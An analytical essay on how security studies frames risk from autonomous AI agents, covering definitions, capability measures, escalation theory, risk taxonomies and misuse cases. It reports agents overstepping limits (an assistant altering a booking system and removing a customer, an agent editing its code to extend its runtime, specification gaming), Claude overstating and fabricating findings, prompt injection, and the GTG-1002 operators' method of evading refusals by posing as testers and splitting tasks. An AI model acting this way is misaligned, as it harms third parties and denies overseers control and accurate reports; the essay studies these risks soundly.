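# Agentic Risk in Security Studies: How Autonomous AI Agents Are Framed as an International Security Problem

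## AI agents and the basic terms of security studies

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and uses tools to carry them out under limited supervision. Companies sell AI agents for writing software, serving customers and monitoring computer networks, and armed forces are considering them for intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. Security studies is the branch of international relations that deals with war, threats of force and how states protect themselves. Its scholars were late to study AI agents, and did so out of concern about what is loosely called agentic risk. This is the risk of harm that depends on an AI system itself choosing some of the actions that lead to it.

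*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an international foundation with 54 member states, is one of the fuller treatments so far. Rickli and Knappe see a gap in the security literature and try to fill it. They borrow much of their vocabulary from computer science, and these terms need some explanation before they can be related to deterrence and escalation.

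### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A plain chatbot is little more than this model, which answers a person's question and then does nothing until the next one. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary of a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert distinguish generative AI, which creates content, from agents, which act.

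Developers turn a language model into an agent mostly through ordinary engineering around the model. They connect it to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, an email account or a payment service. They give it a memory, which at its simplest is a running record of the goal, the steps so far and their results. They also run it in a loop. The model can only produce text, but the surrounding software reads that text, executes any commands in it and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. According to Simon and colleagues, developers introduced such connections to address known weaknesses of the models, adding a search engine to reduce invented facts and outside storage to compensate for a short memory. The same connections also let a model's output change things outside the chat window.

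*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, includes an everyday task that can be traced through the loop. A user types "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight", and the model works out the steps without anyone specifying them. On the first pass, it produces a plan to pick a recipe, list the ingredients, find a shop that delivers before evening, order, and print the recipe. On the second, it issues a search command, and the software returns some recipes. On the third, it sends the ingredient list to a shop. If the shop has run out of dark chocolate, the user's request doesn't cover what to do, so the model has to check the result against the goal and revise the plan, perhaps by trying another shop or switching to a recipe with cocoa powder. It then places the order, reads the confirmation, and finds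 that the delivery time fits "tonight", which ends the loop.

The same white paper describes a version of this example that goes wrong. A user who lives nowhere near Japan asks the agent for supplies to make a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The error was a step the agent chose itself, with no attacker, no bad intention and no fault in the payment tool.

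### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy and agency are different, although everyday speech treats them as the same. Autonomy is the capacity to act without step-by-step human direction, and even a very simple machine can have a lot of it. Agency is the degree to which a system can adapt its actions to reach goals in complex settings with little direct supervision. A landmine is autonomous because it can explode years after it was laid without further human instruction, but it has little agency because it can do nothing else. Rickli and Knappe treat autonomy as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

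The four components used to grade agency come from a white paper by Shavit and colleagues. The paper defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...". It then divides this definition into the four components and gives two examples for each.

| Component | What it grades | Less agentic | More agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of goal | How hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach | A program that sorts questions into "law" or "programming" | A system that correctly answers analytical questions in both fields |
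| Complexity of environment | How many fields, parties and tools the system can cope with, and over how long a time | Expert play at chess only | Expert play at any board game |
| Adaptability | How well the system reacts to the unexpected | A customer-service program with fixed rules | A human customer-service worker |
| Independent execution | How reliably the system reaches its goals with little human help | A car that needs a driver at all times | A car that drives itself in certain circumstances |

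Rickli and Knappe omit the word "complex" before "goals" when they quote the borrowed definition, but this changes little because goal complexity reappears as one of the four components. Their next endnote after the list of components cites a different work, a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on harms from agentic systems, which grades agency by other properties. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), these include underspecification, meaning that a system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, and directness of impact.

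The difference between the lists matters for security because none of the GCSP paper's four components measures how much a system can change or break. An agent that orders groceries would get the same grade as an equally skilled agent with access to a power grid. Chan's list does count impact, and so does a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that Simon and colleagues describe. That scale consists of autonomy, efficacy (how many effects a system can have in the world, and how large), goal complexity and generality. A high score on the GCSP paper's scale therefore means that a system can find its own way to a goal, and how dangerous that is depends on what the system has access to.

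A highly agentic system does not necessarily have a will of its own either. Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation, and assume that people set the goals. Rickli and Knappe agree that present systems extend human agency by delegation, because the broad goals still come from outside the machine. The machine supplies the intermediate steps, as in the plane ticket example.

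A product sold as an "AI agent" may not be one. The GCSP paper cites a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of firms advertising agentic AI actually offered it. The rest had relabelled chatbots and assistants, a practice known as agent washing. Counts of "AI agents" in a defence ministry's procurement list are likely to be inflated in the same way.

### How long agents can work, and how reliably

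The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in programming, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve passes 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself runs.

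Horizons have grown fast. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Rickli and Knappe, writing three months later, still give a doubling time of seven months, but that is an average over the six years to early 2025 and understates the recent pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, was METR's next large update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. That figure comes through two news outlets and deserves some caution.

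Numbers from real workplaces are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, covers the research tasks that the company's staff hand to agents. The estimated rate of unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training and in 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

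Agents can complete tasks that take a working week on METR's tests, but have less than an even chance of completing half a day's work inside OpenAI, and these results are hard to reconcile. Naam's commentary essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, blames the benchmarks, arguing that tests marked by computer favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. METR partly concedes this in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which report that agents score substantially lower when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update tried some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models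 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Naam goes too far in treating the company data as the truth that the charts fail to match. OpenAI's tasks were never a fixed set, and the two measurements differ in more than the messiness of their tasks.

The horizon figures are also less certain than they appear. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of the older model GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

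Reliability is the larger difficulty for military uses, since few commanders would accept a system that fails half the time. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put reliable performance far lower, at some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It also found that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Even small error rates add up quickly in such workflows, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair a mistake will get through a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

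Nobody has a good measurement of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. METR says measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends look alike. But both figures come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the two figures are not fully independent. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure. The similarity between the two trends is therefore partly a product of the method, and it is weak evidence for a claim about 99%.

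The claim that AI agents have improved unevenly seems solid. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a machine can check success automatically, because training by trial and reward works best there. These tasks include breaking into a computer, where the intrusion either works or doesn't, but not reading a rival government's intentions.

### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would do it more harm than good. A state can threaten retaliation, for example with nuclear missiles on submarines, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. It can also make an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by defending a network well, which they call deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment works only if the adversary believes the threat and understands which act would trigger it, and if the victim can tell who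 acted.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in fear of each other. Two nuclear powers whose submarines can survive any surprise attack are fairly stable, because neither gains by striking first. If one side finds a way to track the other's submarines, stability declines even if that side never attacks. The other side now has a reason to launch early in a crisis, before its submarines can be destroyed, and to build more weapons between crises.

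A related problem is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. When one state arms purely for its own protection, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms as well. The first state ends up less safe than before, although neither wanted a war. The dilemma is worse when the means of defence look like the means of attack. For example, a government can use software that searches networks for weak points on its own systems or on someone else's.

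Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Analysts sort it by what the people in charge intended and knew.

Deliberate escalation is a step that leaders take knowing it will widen or intensify the conflict. In September 1965, when Pakistani armour was pressing Indian forces in Kashmir, India's leaders opened a second front to relieve the pressure, sending troops across the international border towards Lahore.

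Inadvertent escalation also involves a deliberate act, but one that crosses a line the actor did not know mattered to the other side. In October 1950, for example, American-led United Nations forces advanced north through Korea to destroy the rest of the North Korean army. Beijing had sent a warning through the Indian ambassador, but Washington thought it was a bluff, and Chinese troops entered the war that month.

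Accidental escalation starts from an act that no leader ordered or wanted. On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft bombed central London, by most accounts because their crews had lost their way. Britain raided Berlin the following night, and two weeks later the German air force turned to mass attacks on London. An AI agent that enters a foreign network while pursuing a task set by its operators would fit this definition awkwardly, because nobody ordered the intrusion but it served a task that people had ordered. The affected government would see only the intrusion.

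## What "agentic risk" means and where its limits lie

People who talk about agentic risk usually have in mind an event like that intrusion. The phrase has no settled definition in security studies. Scholars in the field write about agentic AI, autonomous weapons and escalation, but no security journal seems to have defined "agentic risk" itself. The term is also easy to confuse with "agential risk", the philosopher Émile Torres's name for the danger from people who might use a powerful technology to cause a catastrophe.

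One of the few explicit definitions comes from outside scholarship. NHIMG's *Agentic risk*, a trade glossary entry, defines the term as the exposure created by any AI system that can decide, use tools or act with little human intervention. The "or" makes this definition very broad, since ordinary automation, such as a program that pays invoices under a fixed rule, also acts without a person and did not need a new term.

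Definitions of "agentic" also vary. *Lost in Definition*, by Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares how technology firms and consultancies define AI agents across seven features, including memory, planning and reliance on a language model. Autonomy was the only feature that every firm required, but the firms disagreed about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. If a defence ministry defined agentic risk as "the risk from AI agents", the term's meaning would depend on how its supplier defined an agent.

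### Cybersecurity, AI safety and security policy

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is practical guidance for organisations that build, buy or run agents, including in critical infrastructure and defence. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

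| Class | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Builders set up components, permissions or network boundaries badly | A customer-support agent relies on permissions from start-up, so an attacker can reach billing and refunds |
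| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, or someone exploits how it behaves | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass faults to one another | A small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly, accept invented outputs as true and pick up a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why something happened | Several agents handle a payment that turns out wrong, and fragmented logs hide which of them erred |

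These classes are based on what a security team can fix. In the first three scenarios the harm starts with an attacker or an insider, and the agent's own choices contribute little. "Structural" here refers to the connections between components, whereas in security studies structural risk means that a technology changes the incentives of rival actors.

AI safety researchers came to the subject earlier. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

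- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its builders had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or look far ahead.

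In a literature review, for example, a person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic, so the user no longer decides which papers matter.

The harms that concern Chan and colleagues are often spread across a society and slow to appear. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. No security team would have flagged it, because no one broke in and no single decision looked important. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from bugs, so a system can cause agentic harm while working properly.

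Security policy researchers look at armed forces and relations between states. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes alignment problems from interaction problems. In alignment problems, an agent's actions differ from what its user wanted. Interaction problems can arise between agents even when each works as intended, and SIPRI considers limiting them especially necessary. CSIS is more concerned with what happens inside a headquarters. A planning assistant might reduce debate among staff officers and make it unclear who is responsible for a flawed plan. Testing the software alone would not reveal these effects.

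The cybersecurity agencies focus on protecting an organisation's systems, Chan and colleagues on protecting a society, and the security researchers on protecting peace and sound command. All three are concerned with systems that select some of their own steps.

### Amplified and agent-specific risks

The GCSP paper has the most developed classification for security purposes. Rickli and Knappe divide the risks into those that agents amplify and those that are specific to agents. The amplified risks include errors and invented facts, bias, opacity, misalignment, leaks of sensitive data and malicious use. Chatbots carry all of these risks too, but a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone acts on it, while an agent's can pass into other programs before anyone has read it.

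The agent-specific risks include new routes of attack and the problem of giving software its own identity and credentials. Rickli and Knappe add coordination failures between agents, unpredictable behaviour that emerges only in groups of agents, and harmful subgoals such as self-preservation or deceiving an overseer.

The division is a helpful start, but several risks could go on either side. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rickli and Knappe put it among the agent-specific risks, whereas ASD's ACSC and its partners list it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. Both choices are defensible, because injection also works on a plain chatbot but becomes much more dangerous once the model can send emails or run code. Misalignment is also hard to classify, since it counts as an amplified risk while deception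 of overseers, one of its most feared symptoms, counts as agent-specific.

Some of the examples are also weak. To show how agents might set off cascading failures, Rickli and Knappe point to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value. Automated trading programs can make such crashes worse, but those programs long predate language-model agents. Other entries are hardly security risks. High computing costs, and a finding that 80% of multi-agent projects fail, are mainly reasons agents may spread slowly.

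It would be better to treat "amplified" and "agent-specific" as two ends of a scale, and to place each risk by how much of its harm would remain if the system could no longer choose its own steps.

### Who sets the goals

Rickli and Knappe argue that current agents only extend human agency. They base this view on a distinction between human-agency AI, which pursues broad goals that people give it, and machine-agency AI, which would generate its own. They compare current agents to an estate agent, who acts within the authority a client has granted. In separate advice, ASD's ACSC (2026) likewise says that people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and agents carry out the actions.

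People set an agent's broad goals, but this is only partly reassuring, because the agent works out how to meet them. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. This leaves the server unprotected, which nobody asked for. Such behaviour is called specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

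Rickli and Knappe report an experiment in which a research agent under a time limit tried to change its own code to extend its running time. More time would have helped with the assigned task, so the attempt can be explained without assuming the machine had a will of its own. The experiment does show that machine-set subgoals can diverge from human-set goals quite early, well before the more serious degrees of loss of control.

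People also remain responsible for what they delegate to an AI agent. Chan and colleagues stress that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the machine. They compare its operators to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Governments will be tempted to disclaim this responsibility when one of their agents embarrasses them.

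### Accident, misuse and structure

Security scholars had a way to sort AI risks before language-model agents existed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the usual division into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with a forged video meant to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

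Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both perspectives tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. They used the European railway system before the First World War as an example. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent but contested reading this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Kilian later developed the structural perspective in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), using ideas from research on complex systems.

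The same event can look different from the accident and structural perspectives. After a self-driving Uber car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. From the accident perspective, the remedy is better engineering, while from the structural perspective it is changing the pressures on engineers, for instance through regulation and liability.

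Agentic risk classifies harm by how it comes about, through steps that the system selected, whereas misuse is defined by intention. It is not a fourth perspective alongside misuse, accident and structural risk, because harm of all three kinds can come about this way. A criminal who tells an agent to steal money and leaves the method to it has misused the agent, but the harm still results from the agent's choices. The plane ticket to Japan was an accident that also resulted from an agent's choices. If two rival navies let agents plan their patrols because each fears falling behind, the pressure on them is structural, but a collision could still result from a course that one of the agents picked.

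Much of the harm AI causes doesn't involve an agent. A forged video can do damage without any system choosing an action. A state may also attack early because it fears an adversary's AI-assisted submarine tracking, even if neither side uses an agent.

Technical researchers have run into the same confusion. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, notes that many classifications list prompt injection alongside unauthorised access, even though prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is a way that risk shows itself. It proposes recording the source of a risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm separately. There is more evidence for some combinations of these than for others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, reports that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency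 worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

The distinction affects policy. Restricting who can obtain a powerful system may reduce misuse, but it does not stop an honest user's agent from taking a harmful shortcut. Limits on what an agent can do without approval help in both cases.

### A working definition and a test

The definition of agentic risk given at the start depends on whether an AI system itself chooses some of the actions that lead to the harm. This is a working definition that no agency or journal has adopted. It is based on a concern shared by cybersecurity, AI safety and security policy, and it does not specify who is harmed or whether anyone intended the harm.

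A harm counts as agentic when it would have taken a different form if a person had chosen every intermediate step. If it would have taken the same form, AI may still have contributed, for example by supplying knowledge, but not through its choice of actions.

Here, "a person" must mean whoever set the task, or someone working for them with the same aims. Replacing a bank robber with an honest citizen would prevent the robbery, but it would show nothing about the robber's tools. "This form" covers who or what is harmed, how badly, and through which acts. A choice can be made in advance, so a designer who writes a rule that one event must trigger a certain response has chosen that response. This last condition is needed to exclude simple automatic devices such as thermostats.

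The test is harder to apply after an incident than in theory, because it depends on what would have happened with a person in the agent's place, and nobody can rerun the event to find out. Investigators would have to work from instructions, permissions and logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs can be huge and hard to interpret, and that an agent may act differently in response to prompts that appear identical. Many answers will therefore be a matter of degree.

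### Five hard cases

Suppose a chatbot explains to someone how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and that person then does the laboratory work. The explanation may have been essential, but the person chose and carried out every later step. According to *The AI Agent Index*, chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, whereas agents can cause it directly. The pathogen case is therefore misuse and falls outside agentic risk, though it could easily be worse than anything an agent does. It would become partly agentic if the system also found suppliers and ordered the materials, choosing for itself how to do so.

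A ship's automatic gun also falls outside the definition, but it is a closer case than the chatbot. In June 1996 the gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target during an exercise. Both airmen survived. The case is close because no one had picked out that aircraft, so the harm may seem to depend on a choice by the machine. However, the gun's designers had fixed in advance what counted as a target and what the gun would do next, and the crew had put it into operation. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency. For newer weapons that recognise targets through training instead of written rules, it is much less clear that any person chose the criteria.

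The agencies give the example of an agent that monitors email. An attacker sends it a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent downloads malware. A clerk reading the same inbox might fall for a false invoice, but would be unlikely to obey a command addressed to a machine. The harm therefore depends on the agent's choice to treat a stranger's text as an order, which makes it an agentic risk as well as misuse. The agent contributes less to the harm as the attacker dictates more of the steps. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents in long tasks, classifies hostile text as a risk from the environment, separate from risks that originate in the agent. This is a sensible way to record where the problem began, but the harm still occurs through the agent's actions.

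The firewall scenario in the joint guidance looks similar, but it was misuse made possible by poor access control, even though the agencies classify it as a behaviour risk. The insider explicitly asked the agent to delete the logs, and it complied. A simple script with the same permissions would have done the same damage.

The clearest case is an agent that exceeds its task, as happened on a small scale in Australia. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user presumably would not have removed anyone to get a place, and as reported, only the agent chose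 the step that caused the harm. The stakes were trivial, but an agent told to restore a military communications link could take a similar shortcut through someone else's network.

The last case is a planning agent whose proposal a commander approves without reading. Formally, a person made the decision, and people may carry out every order in the plan. The agent would score low on directness of impact in Chan and colleagues' list, since a human stands between its output and the world. But the commander did not choose the steps in the plan. If the plan includes a strike on a radar station that also serves the adversary's nuclear warning system, and the commander's own staff would have left that station alone, the harm is agentic.

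If the commander had read, understood and approved the plan, a person would have chosen those steps, and the danger would have been the older one of bad advice. The same software can therefore pose an agentic risk in one headquarters and not in another, depending on how well people review its work. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), an article in *International Affairs*, goes further and treats AI decision-support systems in general as active participants in decisions. This seems too broad here, because a program that only ranks incoming reports can greatly influence a commander without choosing any action. The commander's case is becoming less hypothetical. Davidovic (2026) observes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that militaries are increasingly building language-model agents into intelligence analysis and battlefield management.

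### Is it only a new name for automation risk?

A sceptic could object that all this relabels problems engineers have known for decades. Parts of the joint guidance support this objection. Its procurement scenario is an example of what the agencies call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. The agencies also recommend handling agent security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Many of their remedies, such as minimal access rights, separated networks and constant monitoring, are standard practice for ordinary software.

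The sceptic is largely right about privilege and configuration risks. An overprivileged script is dangerous for much the same reasons as an overprivileged agent, and the test would exclude most of these cases from agentic risk.

The objection works less well for behaviour. Chan and colleagues name two ways in which agentic systems differ from those studied in earlier research on automated decision-making. People give an agentic system a task without low-level instructions, and the system may work for a long time in an open-ended environment. An auditor can list what a program that decides benefit claims might do (grant the claim, refuse it or pass it on), but cannot make such a list for an agent with a browser and an email account. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, gives an example of a failure that a passive prediction system cannot have,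 in which an agent with permission to delete files interprets an instruction too broadly.

This also weakens some of the standard remedies. To apply the rule of minimal access, an organisation must know beforehand what a job requires, but much of an agent's appeal is that its user doesn't have to work that out. An agent with tight permissions keeps stopping to ask for approval, while nobody can say in advance what it will do with loose ones. The agencies acknowledge part of the problem, writing that controls designed for human actors do not always work well for agents and that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents.

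The difference is still one of degree, and Chan and colleagues describe their work as continuing the research on automated decisions. Some claims of novelty in the security literature also need better examples. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that international norms for cyberspace presume human intent behind every action, and that agentic defence undermines these norms because escalation could now happen automatically through blocking, rerouting or deception. The worry about norms is reasonable, but firewalls have blocked traffic automatically under fixed rules for decades. A stronger example would be a defensive system that answered an attack with a measure nobody had planned or approved.

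## Misuse: agents as instruments of states, criminals and armed groups

There is more evidence of misuse than of most other agentic risks, and much of it comes from the companies whose products people misuse. Some of the most detailed accounts are from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic can see much of what its customers' agents do, which few outsiders can, but it has a commercial interest in its models looking powerful and its safeguards looking effective.

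### What an agent adds

A malicious actor could already use a chatbot to learn about a type of attack, correct a faulty program or draft a fraudulent email. An agent can also do the work itself, on several targets at once. It can save notes, resume days later or run on a schedule while its owner is away, which helps with slow work such as espionage. It can also work quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

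Skill is harder to separate from information, since people can learn skills from a chatbot, but an agent can do the work without its user learning how. The same criminals often set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let the agent work out how each victim's systems were built, which they may not have understood themselves.

In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the help was close to what a chatbot provides. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weaker models about experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help to detect a pandemic strain or to create one. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical and doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. Any danger came from the laboratory programme, which people were running.

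Most malicious users of AI still seem to want help preparing attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Yet 80% had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so most of these users had an agent but used it largely to build tools.

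The study rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. The rating is Anthropic's own, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for malicious users in general.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, and spent the next ten days mapping it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical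 manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The instances mostly used ordinary, freely available security programs, and the group contributed the software that connected them.

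| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Survey | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel and looked for weaknesses | Almost nothing |
| Break-in | Prepared and tested a way in, then used it | Whether to go ahead |
| Movement inside the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
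| Theft | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. It doesn't explain how it calculated these shares. In one of its examples, the model works on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, extracting a database takes the model two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest times do too, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the working time, so the percentage depends heavily on what one counts. A share of the work is also a poor measure of control, because the operators chose every target and could have stopped an attack at any approval point.

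Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 was misuse because Claude was doing what its operators wanted, unlike the agents that entered outside systems in 2026 without being asked to. By the test set out earlier, the harm was also partly agentic. People picked the target organisations, so human hackers with the same aims would have attacked the same ones. But Claude chose which weaknesses to pursue, which credentials to try where and which stolen files looked valuable. A human team might well have taken different data, and a small one could hardly have worked on so many targets at once. Whether a state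 is legally responsible for steps that none of its officials chose is a separate question.

### Doubts about the evidence

Several security specialists were unconvinced. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for a lack of transparency and for describing actions that existing tools could perform. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Beaumont also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders search for the same intruder. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get these models to comply in ways that nobody else can.

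Beaumont's complaint about the missing traces is the most serious, because without them outsiders could hardly check the break-ins, the link to China or the model's share of the work. Anthropic's argument that the model worked autonomously also has a gap, because it treats the operation's pace, several actions per second at its peak, as proof. The pace shows that no person was typing each command, but an ordinary scanning program is at least as fast and makes no choices. Logs of the model weighing one route against another would be better evidence, but Anthropic only summarised them.

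Tentler's objection is weaker, since Anthropic describes how the attackers got the model to carry out their requests by posing as testers and hiding the purpose of each job. They also failed against most of their targets. Beaumont's point about existing tools is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which the group used such tools but needed less labour to operate them. The method was at least feasible. CyberScoop notes that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar system that used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

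Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with the other banned accounts. It had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and some low-risk ones had used more. GTG-1002 differed in having software that let the model chain techniques together. This counts against the idea that AI gave the group new attack techniques, though the data come from the same company.

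A highly capable, state-linked group ran the campaign, as Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, so the case is poor evidence that anyone can now run one like it. In their view, it shows that AI can save such a group time and labour, and that weaker groups may benefit later.

### Later cases

If Anthropic is right, weaker actors were running comparable campaigns within months. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used agents against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, and built a search service that exposed the personal data of people affiliated with a political movement. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and ran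 13 agents that gathered public military and government material on a schedule.

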